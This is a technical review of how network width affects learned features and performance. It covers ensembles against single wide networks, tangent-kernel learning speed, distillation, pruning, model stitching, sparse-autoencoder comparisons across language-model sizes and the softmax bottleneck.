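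The theory of infinitely wide networks predicts this shared shape. Under μP, each neuron in a layer should behave like an independent draw from one distribution, which depends on the task but not on the seed. If two networks are both wide enough for this to hold, the wider one only has more draws, and a pool of the narrower ones should contain the same kinds of neurons. As with CKA, though, networks could agree in this way even if one lacked a low-variance direction that the other had, and Vyas and colleagues did not run a regression that would detect this.

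On the harder tasks, the loss curves of narrow and wide networks matched early in training, but the narrow networks later fell behind. The wider a network was, the later this happened. GPT-2-style transformers trained on C4, a large collection of web text, followed the same pattern. A width of 4,000 is therefore enough for one pass through Wikitext-103, but longer training would probably require a wider network.

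After two passes through ImageNet and one through Wikitext-103, the training loss closely followed

loss = C · N^(−β) + D

where D is the estimated loss at infinite width. If narrow networks differed from the infinite-width limit only by small corrections, β would be 1 for every task. The fitted values differed between tasks and were far from 1, so late in training the narrow networks had departed from the limit by more than a small correction.

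These thresholds fit the regressions of Duzgun and colleagues. Their half-width ResNet-18s, with 32 to 256 channels per layer, matched the full-width network, while the narrowest, with 4 to 32, fell far short. The comparison is loose because Duzgun and colleagues trained repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset.

### What averaging cannot remove

Suppose four narrow networks with different seeds receive an image of a car with one working headlight. The right output is 1, and the networks give 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Their average squared error is 0.075. If we average the outputs first, we get 0.75, with a squared error of 0.0625. The difference, 0.0125, is the variance of the outputs across seeds, which averaging removes.

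In general, if f̄ is the average output over all possible seeds and y is the right answer, an ensemble of K networks has an expected squared error of

(f̄ − y)² + variance / K

A larger ensemble shrinks the second term but does not change the first. If the narrow networks all tend to give outputs that are too low, their average will tend to be too low as well. Suppose a very wide network gives 0.95 for the same car, with a squared error of 0.0025. The remaining 0.06 is the error that narrow networks have in common and a very wide network does not have, which is called the bias of narrower width.

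Vyas and colleagues found that this bias was much larger than the variance in their narrower networks. Averaging narrow networks lowered the loss a little, but a single wider network did better than the ensemble. The gap was larger on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 than on CIFAR-5m. At large widths, the bias and variance were both small, so averaging or widening made little difference.

The ensembles were small, but larger ones probably would not have closed the gap. On ImageNet, ensembles of three, four and five networks had nearly identical losses. For squared error, an ensemble of five already removes four-fifths of the variance.

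### Why narrow networks fall behind

A shared bias could mean that every narrow network lacks some feature, but Vyas and colleagues traced at least part of it to the order in which networks learn. Their explanation uses the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The gradients are taken with respect to all the weights, so K measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the output for input x. The eigenvectors of this kernel are patterns of outputs across the inputs. In lazy training the kernel stays fixed, and the network learns each pattern independently, at a speed set by its eigenvalue λₖ. If cₖ² is the amount of the target that lies along pattern k, the loss after training for time t is

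L(t) = Σₖ cₖ² e^(−2λₖt)

A narrow network could learn more slowly because its kernel's eigenvalues are smaller or because more of the target lies along patterns that it learns slowly. Vyas and colleagues tested both possibilities by training small lazy networks on a quadratic function of five inputs. They averaged the kernel over many seeds, which removes the variance and leaves the bias. The eigenvalues hardly changed with width, but more of the target lay along slow patterns in the narrower networks.

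Two patterns are enough to show how much this can matter. Let one have an eigenvalue of 1 and the other 0.1, at both widths. If a wide network has 90% of the target in the fast pattern, its loss at t = 3 is

0.9 · e^(−6) + 0.1 · e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.057

If a narrow network has 80% in the fast pattern, its loss at the same time is about 0.112, nearly twice as high. At t = 30, both losses are below 0.001. In this example, the narrow network can represent the whole target but takes longer to learn it.

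Vyas and colleagues found the same result in the kernels of ResNet-18 networks after training on CIFAR-5m. The eigenvalues were consistent across widths. In wider networks, the target lay more along the patterns that are learned quickly, but predicted learning speed differed only slightly. The formula is exact only for a fixed kernel, and strong feature learning reduced the effect in the small networks. It is therefore uncertain how much of the larger gap on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 comes from slow learning.

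### More dimensions with more width

Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, measured how many of the tangent kernel's patterns play a substantial part in learning. They divided each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues, so that the resulting shares pᵢ add up to 1, and calculated the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2. Shares of 2/3 and 1/3 give about 1.9, because one pattern dominates.

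Nikolaou and colleagues trained plain networks with three or four layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The effective rank rose with width up to about 500 neurons on the first two datasets and about 1,000 on CIFAR-10, then levelled off. They concluded that a wider network uses its extra capacity to bring more dimensions into learning. When they replaced some training images with noisy copies of others from the same class, leaving less variety to learn, the effective rank rose less during training.

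The effective rank may have stopped rising because of how the networks were initialised, not because they had run out of features to learn. Nikolaou and colleagues used LeCun initialisation, a standard choice that makes networks lazy as they widen. In the four-layer networks, at least, the kernel's growth during training, relative to its starting size, began to fall at roughly the width where the effective rank stopped rising. They interpret this width as the largest that supports feature learning and note that language models are more than ten times wider. But that limit is specific to their scaling rule. Under μP, features still change during training as width grows, so the plateau could come later or not at all.

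Nikolaou and colleagues also trained on only 100 images, which leaves little to learn. A rising effective rank does not establish that wide networks have new features, because a kernel built from a few random neurons usually has fewer strong patterns than one built from many, even if all the neurons come from the same population. Several narrow networks together might have as high an effective rank as one wide network, but the researchers did not pool them.

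### Training repeatedly on the same data

In Vyas and colleagues' main experiments, the networks saw few repeated images or texts, and wider networks did better. When the researchers trained for many passes on 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, the loss on the training images kept changing with width even among the widest networks, but on new images the networks still converged as width grew. With a different image classifier trained on ImageNet, the loss curves of different widths separated sharply after about five passes, once the networks began to overfit.

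The order sometimes reversed when labels were noisy. Vyas and colleagues trained networks for many passes on 50,000 images, half of them with noisy labels. The variance across seeds was much larger than with clean labels, and some ensembles of narrower networks did better on new images than ensembles of wider ones. The researchers suspect that this reversal can happen only when training repeats data. One possible reason for it is that the wider networks memorised the false labels more thoroughly.

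Ensembling helps here because networks with different seeds make different mistakes when they fit noise, and these mistakes partly cancel. The narrow ensemble can therefore do better even if it has no features that the wide one lacks.

### Ensembles against one network of the same size

The comparisons so far did not hold the total number of parameters fixed. If they had, the ensemble would have lower variance than the wide network. Sixteen narrow networks have about as many parameters as one deep network four times as wide. Vyas and colleagues report that variance is inversely proportional to width, so the wide network has a quarter of a narrow network's variance, while the ensemble has a sixteenth. The wide network outperforms the ensemble only if its lower bias outweighs its higher variance.

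This advantage disappears in random-feature models, which keep a hidden layer of random neurons fixed and train only the readout. Their number of trained parameters equals their width, so 16 narrow models have as many trained parameters as one model 16 times as wide, and both options cut the variance to about a sixteenth. These models act much like lazy networks and are simple enough to analyze exactly.

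Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied random-feature models with more features than training points. Such a model can fit every training point exactly, and training picks the solution with the smallest weights. They argue that an infinite ensemble of these models makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide one, so narrower width adds no bias once each member has more features than training points.

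They state this as an exact equality under mild conditions, but a small example suggests that it can be only approximate. The example has one training input, with a target of 1, and one new input. Each random feature has either the values 1 and 0 on these two inputs or the values 2 and 2, with equal probability. An infinitely wide model then predicts 0.8 for the new input. Models with two features predict 0.65 on average across seeds, and models with ten features predict 0.78, so the bias shrinks quickly as features are added. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the equality is exact.

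When each member has fewer features than there are training points, the ensemble behaves differently from a very wide model. Each member is too small to fit the data, and averaging many of them has an effect similar to a penalty on large weights. The members' width sets the strength of the penalty, so adding more members of the same width does not remove it.

Dern and colleagues also trained real networks to predict house prices from 12,000 examples. Ensembles of networks with 256 neurons per layer had almost the same error as single larger networks with the same total number of parameters. They cite a 2022 study by Abe and colleagues that found a similar result for images. The predictions of ensembles, such as one of four ResNet-18s, correlated strongly with those of a single larger network, even on unfamiliar kinds of images.

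In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Chaudhry and colleagues (2024) compared one large model with ensembles of smaller models that have the same total number of features, giving each the best possible ridge penalty. They proved, under a standard approximation for random features, that splitting the features among more models always raises the expected error. A larger model does better because tuning its penalty can hold the bias constant while its variance falls faster than an ensemble's would.

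Splitting a fixed number of features among several models sometimes barely hurts performance. Ruben and colleagues divided 1,024 features among different numbers of models and trained them on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The error rose noticeably only when the number of features per model was close to or below the number of training images. When each model had many more features than there were training images, the error depended on the total number of features and hardly at all on how they were divided, which agrees with Dern and colleagues.

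When the members have far fewer features than there are training images, the division matters much more. Ruben and colleagues derived how fast the error falls as the total number of features M grows. For hard tasks, the error falls roughly as

M^(−2αrℓ)

where α describes how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues shrink and r how much of the target lies in the leading patterns. The number ℓ describes how the new features are used. It is 1 if they all go into making the models wider and 0 if they all go into adding members of the same width. On the two-class CIFAR-10 task, α is about 1.33 and r about 0.038. If all the growth goes into width, doubling M lowers the error by about 7%. If it is shared equally between wider and more numerous models (ℓ = 1/2), the error falls by only about 3%. If it all goes into more members, the error eventually stops falling, because the remaining error is bias.

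These theorems don't cover networks that learn features. In an early version of their paper, Ruben and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and transformers on C4, using μP. A single large network did better than any ensemble with the same number of parameters, provided they tuned both weight decay and the strength of feature learning. In a later version, they argue that if a deep ensemble beats one well-tuned large network, feature learning must be responsible, since lazy networks are kernel methods.

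A possible case of this comes from language models trained on very little text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), passing over them 8 to 16 times. With ordinary settings, larger models overfitted. When the researchers raised weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual value, the loss fell steadily with size. They then fitted curves to estimate the loss that each approach would reach with unlimited parameters:

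| Approach | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| One ever-larger model | 3.43 |
| Ever more 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for large ensembles | 3.27 |
| Ever more models, each ever larger | 3.17 |

The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. When the loss falls from 3.43 to 3.34, the geometric mean of this probability rises by about 9%.

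The limits are extrapolations from four model sizes and a handful of ensemble members, but they aren't the only evidence that ensembles do better. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below 3.43. According to Kim and colleagues' fitted curve, a single model with the same total of 900 million parameters would reach only about 3.49.

Ensembles outperformed a single large model only when their members were large enough. With 150-million-parameter members, the estimated loss limit as members were added was higher than the limit for a single model as its size increased. A bias caused by the members' small size would produce this result, but Kim and colleagues compared parameter counts and did not isolate width.

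Kim and colleagues suggest that each model learns only some of the useful features in the text and that models with different seeds learn different ones. They take this explanation from *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. If it is right, the pooled models cover features that a larger model misses, as in Zhang and Bottou's transfer tests.

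But the models could also have similar features and differ mainly in what they memorised. Large ensembles did best with about twice as many passes over the text and half the weight decay that worked best for a single model, so each member overfitted more. Averaging would cancel some of that overfitting, as it does with noisy labels. The two explanations cannot be distinguished from the loss alone. A regression between the members' hidden features on new text would help, but Kim and colleagues do not report one.

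The conflict with Ruben and colleagues' experiments is also unresolved. Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes for each single model, but they do not report tuning the strength of feature learning, which might improve the single large model. Scarce data may also favour ensembles, because many passes over little text leave a lot of variance, and an ensemble removes more of it than a single network with the same total number of parameters. With plentiful fresh data, as in Vyas and colleagues' main experiments, bias dominates and one wide network does better.

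A single small model can retain most of an ensemble's gains. Kim and colleagues generated text from an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, mixed it with the original text and trained a new model of the same size as one member. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best 300-million-parameter model trained on the original text alone. When they used one such model as the teacher instead, the new model still reached about 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The smaller models therefore had the capacity to reach a much lower loss than they did with ordinary training.

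## Whether narrow networks can be given wide-network features

Kim and colleagues improved a small model without making it larger by adding text generated by an ensemble to its training data. Other researchers have also tried changing how small or narrow networks get their weights while keeping their size fixed.

### Copying a teacher's outputs

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A classifier gives each class a score z and turns the scores into probabilities. In the version that Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2015, both networks first divide their scores by a temperature τ:

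pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ)

student's loss = −τ² Σⱼ pⱼ(teacher) · ln pⱼ(student)

Suppose a teacher scores a photograph 5 for car, 2 for truck and 0 for ship. At a temperature of τ = 1, the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. At τ = 4, they are 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16, which gives the student much more information about how the teacher ranks the wrong classes.

*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) cites Ba and Caruana (2014) among the early evidence that shallow networks can learn from deep ones. That work concerned depth, but the reasoning also applies to width. If a narrow student network closely matches a wide teacher's outputs, a network of the student's size can closely approximate those outputs. The student may still use different features. For example, if the teacher recognizes cars in photographs by their wheels, the student could match its outputs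 by relying on headlights, provided the photographs show both.

When a network fails to copy a larger one, the result is harder to interpret. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) trained student networks to copy teachers of increasing depth or width. The students disagreed most with the largest teachers and were least accurate after learning from them. Cho and Hariharan concluded that the students had too little capacity.

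*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested student networks with the same architecture as their teachers, so a student with the teacher's weights would be a perfect copy. With a tiny network and plenty of handwritten digits to train on, student and teacher chose the same class on over 99% of test images. With ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the student's training data.

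The students did not fully match their teachers on the images used for copying, either. A ResNet-20 student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 79% of them after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, training still produced a poor copy. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. The student therefore had enough capacity to match the teacher on these images, but training from random weights did not find the right weights.

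The headlight program can fail in the same way. If its second neuron starts dead, training on a teacher's outputs can't revive it, because the gradient for its weights is zero whatever the target is.

Stanton and colleagues do not rule out that limited student capacity contributed to Cho and Hariharan's result, in which copying got worse as teachers grew. They made their own students deeper, which raised agreement by at most a few points, but they did not vary width. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation in *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*. They found that larger teachers give more similar probabilities to the wrong classes, and that students learn better from a large teacher when the differences between these probabilities are increased. If the same student improves when only the teacher's probabilities are changed,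 its size was not the only obstacle.

### Copying hidden features

FitNets, a 2015 method by Romero and colleagues, gives the student hints from one of the teacher's hidden layers. Let T(x) be the teacher's activations in that layer and H(x) the student's. The student learns to reduce

average of ‖T(x) − R(H(x))‖²

where R is a small map, trained with the student, that converts its activations to the teacher's width. If R is linear, the rank bound applies, so a student's layer of 32 neurons can't fully reproduce a teacher's layer that varies in more than 32 dimensions. It could still reproduce any one of the teacher's features, or 32 of them at once, if its earlier layers can compute them.

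*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) describes ResNet-18 students that learned from a ResNet-50 teacher, which has more layers and wider ones. The researchers deliberately chose students that had gained no accuracy. The student trained with hints, which make it match the teacher's hidden features, scored 70.05%, compared with 70.03% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Yet images altered to fool the teacher also fooled the distilled students more often than the ordinary network. The students had picked up some of the teacher's weaknesses, which measuring accuracy alone would have missed. Students that copied only the teacher's outputs showed the same effect, so it does not depend on matching hidden features.

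A more direct test of the features that Duzgun and colleagues' narrow pools failed to reproduce would be to train a narrow network to predict the feature residual. If the network succeeded on new images, that would suggest the gap comes from ordinary training rather than limited capacity. Failure would be stronger evidence of a capacity limit if a wide network with a new seed learned the same target easily. No published study seems to have run this test.

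### Changing how a narrow network trains

Zhang and colleagues improved narrow networks without a teacher. Their 20-neuron solution for 10,000 images of 1,000 pixels each lies close to a particular kind of random initialization.

The proof starts with a network in which half the neurons have random weights and the other half are copies with the sign of each readout weight reversed. The two halves cancel, so the network initially outputs 0 for every image. The 20 neurons have 20,000 input weights, and small changes to these can move the 10,000 outputs in any direction, including straight towards the labels. The outputs move only a little, but multiplying all the readout weights by one constant then makes the outputs match the labels exactly. The proof does not cover ReLU, which isn't smooth.

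They also prove that training can't get stuck at a bad solution near this starting point, as long as no readout weight is zero. Ordinary training of a narrow network tends to leave this region, so their method keeps the readout weights in opposite pairs and, after each step, pulls the input weights back to within a distance ε of their starting values. They prove that the loss is at most of order ε² at any point where this constrained training can come to rest, but they don't prove that it reaches such a point.

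In experiments on synthetic data, Zhang and colleagues varied the width from 20 to 1,200 neurons. Narrow networks had a large error after ordinary training, but the new method reached a low error at every width and for every distance limit ε from 0.1 to 1,000. A limit of 1,000 is too loose to restrict anything, so the mirrored start and paired readout weights must have been enough in that case. Limiting the distance without those two changes did not work for narrow networks.

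On this task, then, the narrow networks had enough capacity to fit the data, and ordinary training failed to find a fit. Other narrow networks, such as Duzgun and colleagues' narrowest classifiers, could underfit for the same reason. But a network can fit the labels without having a wide network's features. When ε is small, the hidden weights hardly change, so the network fits the data with almost random features, much as in lazy training.

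Zhang and colleagues also narrowed the last block of a ResNet-18 from 512 channels to 64 and trained it on a subset of ImageNet. With their method, the narrow network nearly matched the standard network's test accuracy, while ordinary training did noticeably worse at that width. The earlier blocks kept their full width, so the experiment tests only whether the last block can be narrow. I found no follow-up that examines the features learned this way.

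### Cutting a wide network down

Pruning starts with a wide network and removes the parts that seem to matter least. Removing individual weights sets them to zero but doesn't change the number of neurons in each layer. Removing whole neurons or channels makes the network narrower.

The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018, holds that a randomly initialised network contains a sparse subnetwork that can match the full network after training on its own. The subnetwork has to start from its original weights, because it does much worse with new random ones. Since it is made by removing individual weights, it can be as wide as the original network. The hypothesis suggests that width could help training because a wide network has more random starting weights, and so more chances that some of them are good.

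With enough random neurons, choosing which to keep could even replace training. Suppose each neuron in the headlight program has two input weights, a bias and a readout weight, all drawn uniformly at random from between −3 and 3. The chance that all four numbers fall within 0.03 of the right values for h₁ is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, and the chance is the same for h₂. A layer of a billion neurons would almost certainly contain a close copy of each. Keeping one copy of each and removing all the other neurons would leave a narrow, two-neuron detector that works without any training.

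Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared pruned language models with models of the same shape that started from random weights. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the Llama 3.1 design on 200 billion tokens. Its hidden state had 4,096 numbers. They ranked the channels by how strongly they were active, removed the weakest, and retrained the narrow model on another 50 billion tokens. The comparison model trained on those 50 billion tokens alone. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 34%:

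| Parameters removed | Width of hidden state | Random start | Pruned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,072 | 59.9% | 66.3% |
| 62.5% | 2,432 | 56.9% | 64.9% |
| 75% | 1,792 | 56.0% | 61.0% |
| 81.3% | 1,536 | 54.2% | 59.3% |

At every width, models that started from pruned weights scored at least five points higher than models that started from random weights. Models this narrow can therefore do much better than they do after training on 50 billion tokens from a random start. But pruning alone did not leave the models with a working set of wide features. After losing half its parameters but before retraining, the model scored 33.5%, no better than guessing.

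The pruned models also benefited from the 200 billion tokens their parent was trained on. When Xu and colleagues trained the half-size model from a random start on all 250 billion tokens, it reached 67.5%, slightly above the pruned model's 66.3%. The wide parent scored 68.6%, so on these tests it had learned little that the narrow model could not learn with more text.

However, Xu and colleagues' full results make that comparison less certain. The half-size model scored about 69% when they retrained it on only 30 billion tokens, which is higher than it scored with 50 billion and higher than the model trained from scratch on 250 billion scored. More retraining should not lower the score by several points, so something other than the amount of text probably affected one of these runs. Xu and colleagues used only one data order for each setting and did not measure how much results vary between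 runs.

They conclude that pruning gives the smaller network something extra text can't replace only when it removes single weights. With the best such method, the pruned model scored 68.1%, compared with 67.2% for the same sparse design trained from scratch on all the tokens. But models pruned with two of the methods that remove larger parts also kept small leads, of 1.4 and 0.6 points. These gaps are too small to show that a wide network's knowledge survives the removal of single weights but not of whole channels.

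Many practical pruning methods add distillation, which Xu and colleagues left out. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) reports that a Llama 3.1 model cut to about 4 billion parameters was more accurate when the researchers reduced its width than when they removed layers. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) recommends training the pruned model to match only the original model's outputs, unless pruning removed many layers. At these sizes, then, a narrower model can recover much of a wide model's performance without being trained to match its hidden features. Neither result shows which features the narrower model has.

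A pruned network's poor performance doesn't prove that narrow networks lack capacity, because the researchers may have removed the wrong channels or retrained the network too briefly.

### Joining wide layers to narrow ones

Model stitching connects the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another. Researchers freeze both parts and train only a simple layer between them, usually a linear map. If L is the lower part, U the upper part and S the stitching layer, the combined network computes

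output = U(S(L(x)))

The stitching penalty is the error of this combined network minus the error of the network that supplied the upper part. A negative penalty means the borrowed lower layers work better than the originals.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at a quarter of the usual width, the usual width and twice the usual width. Replacing a narrower network's lower layers with those of a wider network improved it, but the reverse swap did not improve the wider network. To check that the stitching layer, which connects the two networks, did not explain the improvement by itself, they also tried lower layers with random weights. The stitched networks then performed much worse, especially when the random layers replaced many layers.

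The stitching layer must compress the wide network's features into as many channels as the narrow network has at that point. The narrow layer could therefore hold better features than its own lower layers produced, though this doesn't show that narrow lower layers could have computed them. In the headlight program, a stitching layer can combine h₁ and h₂ into the single number h₁ − 2h₂, scaled to suit the readout of a one-neuron program. The readout then gives the right answer for every car. One number can represent "exactly one lit", although no program with a single hidden neuron can compute it from the headlights.

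Bansal and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that wider networks learn better versions of the same features. The narrow network's upper layers were not trained on the wide network's features, yet they could use them after a linear adjustment, so at least some of those features must have been similar to the ones they were trained on. But the stitching layer can also drop whatever the upper layers can't use, so the wide network could have entirely new features that don't affect the result.

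Later work gives more reasons for caution about stitching results. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small ResNets could still be accurate when the output of late layers in one was fed into much earlier layers of another. They suspect that the stitching layer finds some other input that produces the right answer, instead of recreating the features that the upper layers normally receive. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) likewise warns that training a stitching layer only on the final output can be too lenient. Training it to match the hidden features directly can be too strict, because it penalises differences that don't affect the later layers' output.

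Even when the lower layers of one narrow network fail to support a wide network's upper layers, the lower layers of several narrow networks combined might succeed. Researchers could test this by placing those lower layers side by side and stitching them to the wide network's upper layers, but we found no published experiment of this kind.

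## Features in language models of different sizes

Researchers compare language models from the same family, which share a design but differ in size, to see how features change as models grow. These comparisons don't isolate width. For example, Pythia-160m has a wider hidden state than Pythia-70m (768 numbers instead of 512), but it also has more layers (12 instead of 6) and predicts text better. Its features may therefore differ because it is deeper or has learned more.

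### Splitting a hidden state into features

Because of superposition, a language model's features rarely correspond to single neurons. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a network with one very wide hidden layer. It learns to rebuild a model's hidden states while keeping only a few of its own units active at a time. For a hidden state x:

fᵢ = σ(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

rebuilt x = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + c

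Unit i detects a feature along the direction eᵢ and writes it back along dᵢ. The function σ sets most units to zero, for instance by keeping only the k largest. The full set of units is called a dictionary.

The toy model of superposition stored two features in the single number h = x₁ − x₂. A dictionary with two units can recover both features, as long as they are never active together. A dictionary with one unit finds only one of them, so a feature that is missing from a dictionary can still be present in the model.

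*SAIF* (2025), a study of how models follow instructions, reports that a dictionary of about 16,000 units for Gemma-2-2B gave almost no interpretable features on a prompt where a dictionary of 65,000 units did well. For Gemma-2-9B, even the smallest dictionary was enough. Someone using only the small dictionaries could have wrongly concluded that the features exist only in the larger model.

### Matching features one by one

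In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two models and paired each feature with the feature in the other model whose activity was most correlated with its own. They removed pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation, pairs whose top five words had nothing in common, and cases where several features shared one partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained.

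They then tested whether the remaining features were arranged similarly in both models, using a version of canonical correlation analysis on the directions dᵢ. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A measure based on the distances between features gave only 0.195, but random pairs still scored close to zero.

Some of the other 80% are punctuation features that may match well, so that figure is not a count of features that only one model has. Both Gemma dictionaries also had 16,384 units, so the larger model's dictionary could not list more features. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model disagree on most features even when only the seed changes. A match rate between two models is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for two dictionaries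 of the same model.

Some features seem to be stable across dictionary sizes and training text. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units for text-embedding models and finds that many features in the small dictionaries have a match in every larger one. Between dictionaries trained on different text, 25–57% of features matched under a strict rule that counts a pair only if neither feature resembles any other, compared with at most 15% of principal components. These stable features would be the best ones to look for in models of different sizes.

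A few studies compare the kinds of features the dictionaries contain. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 16,384 units for every model and learns how long each feature tends to last across tokens. On a scale where higher means longer, the median rose from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that the share of features tied to a single token fell from 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B to 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. Larger models may therefore have more features that depend on context, but these changes in proportion don't establish that the smaller models lack any particular feature.

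*ScopeSAE* (2026) finds more features in larger models, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. But the models come from two families, and the number of units allowed to be active grew with the size of the hidden state, so the settings may have produced some of the increase.

### One dictionary for several models

Instead of matching two dictionaries afterwards, researchers can train one dictionary on both models at once. In a crosscoder, each unit has one direction in model A and another in model B. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares stages of training, classifies units by the relative length of these directions. For two models, this is

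‖d_B‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 0 or 1 marks a feature as exclusive to one model, and a value near 1/2 marks it as shared.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that this method's standard training objective seems to overestimate what models share when their activations differ a lot. Some units classified as shared pointed in opposite directions in the two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tests a remedy that reserves a tenth of the units for shared features, which leaves the rest freer to pick up differences.

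Ognev and colleagues built one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It explained 80.3% of the variance in their hidden states, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. Features active in one model could rebuild another model's hidden state with 74.9% of its variance explained. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), any two models had roughly 24 of their 32 active features in common on the same input. (The paper gives this as a Jaccard overlap of about 0.6.)

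So models from different developers can share a dictionary with little loss in reconstruction. But Ognev and colleagues trained their dictionary partly to rebuild each model from the others' features, which favours sharing, and a rare feature could be lost in the missing three points of variance. Their models are also about the same size. Training such a dictionary on several sizes of model from one family would test the effect of width more directly.

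### Linear maps between hidden states

A linear map between hidden states needs no dictionary. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained a pair of maps for each of three pairs of models, one map in each direction. Each map learned to reproduce the other model's hidden state, and the two also learned to undo each other. The researchers then used the maps to stitch the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other. The table gives the loss on web text:

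| | Pythia-70m and 160m | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma-2-2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers joined | 3 and 4 | 6 and 10 | 20 and 33 |
| Smaller model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Larger model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Smaller model's lower layers, larger model's upper layers | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Larger model's lower layers, smaller model's upper layers | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Larger model, mapped to the smaller size and back | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

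In all three pairs, the fourth row is much worse than the larger model alone, and for GPT-2 it is no better than the small model alone. If the smaller model's features spanned the larger model's at these layers, the fourth row would match the larger model, so the larger hidden state must contain something useful that a linear map can't recover from one smaller model. This is the nearest equivalent in language models to the regressions of Duzgun and colleagues, but they used a pool of small models, which might recover more than one does.

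The last row suggests that storage isn't the main obstacle, at least in GPT-2. Mapping the medium model's 1,024 numbers down to 768 and back raised its loss by only 0.04. A hidden state as narrow as the small model's can therefore hold nearly everything the medium model uses at that layer, even though the small model's own lower layers don't produce it. The increase was larger for Gemma, at 0.30. Some of that increase may come from training the maps to imitate the smaller model, since a map trained only to preserve the larger model's predictions might raise the loss less.

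The result in the fifth row seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues, who improved narrow image classifiers by giving them a wider network's lower layers. Bansal and colleagues trained the connection between the two networks on the task, so it could pass on better features. Chen and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce the smaller model's hidden states, so even a perfect copy would only match the smaller model's loss.

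Individual features often transfer well. On eight classification tasks, a linear probe trained on Pythia-70m was about as accurate on Pythia-160m's mapped hidden states as a probe trained on Pythia-160m itself. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, mapped a direction from Gemma-2B into Gemma-9B and used it to make the larger model write about dogs. Chen and colleagues mapped directions that switch the language of a model's answers. The mapped directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for common languages.

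Successfully transferring a feature from a small model to a large one shows that the large model has it too, but not whether the large model has others. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings, based on two kinds of feature in GPT-2. Features that responded to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features that responded to subject matter, such as food, tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. All of these features came from the small model, and those that failed to transfer are candidates for something the medium model lacks. The suggestion about extra dimensions still needs a test that starts from the medium model's features.

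### The limit at the output layer

Width does impose one definite limit on a language model, at its last step. The output layer has a vector w_v for every token v in the vocabulary and scores each token by its dot product with the hidden state h:

score of v = w_v · h

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the hidden state h has D numbers, the table of scores for all contexts and tokens has a rank of at most D, however many tokens there are. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) credit Yang and colleagues with showing that a model whose hidden state is too small to represent the true table can't predict correctly in every context. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck.

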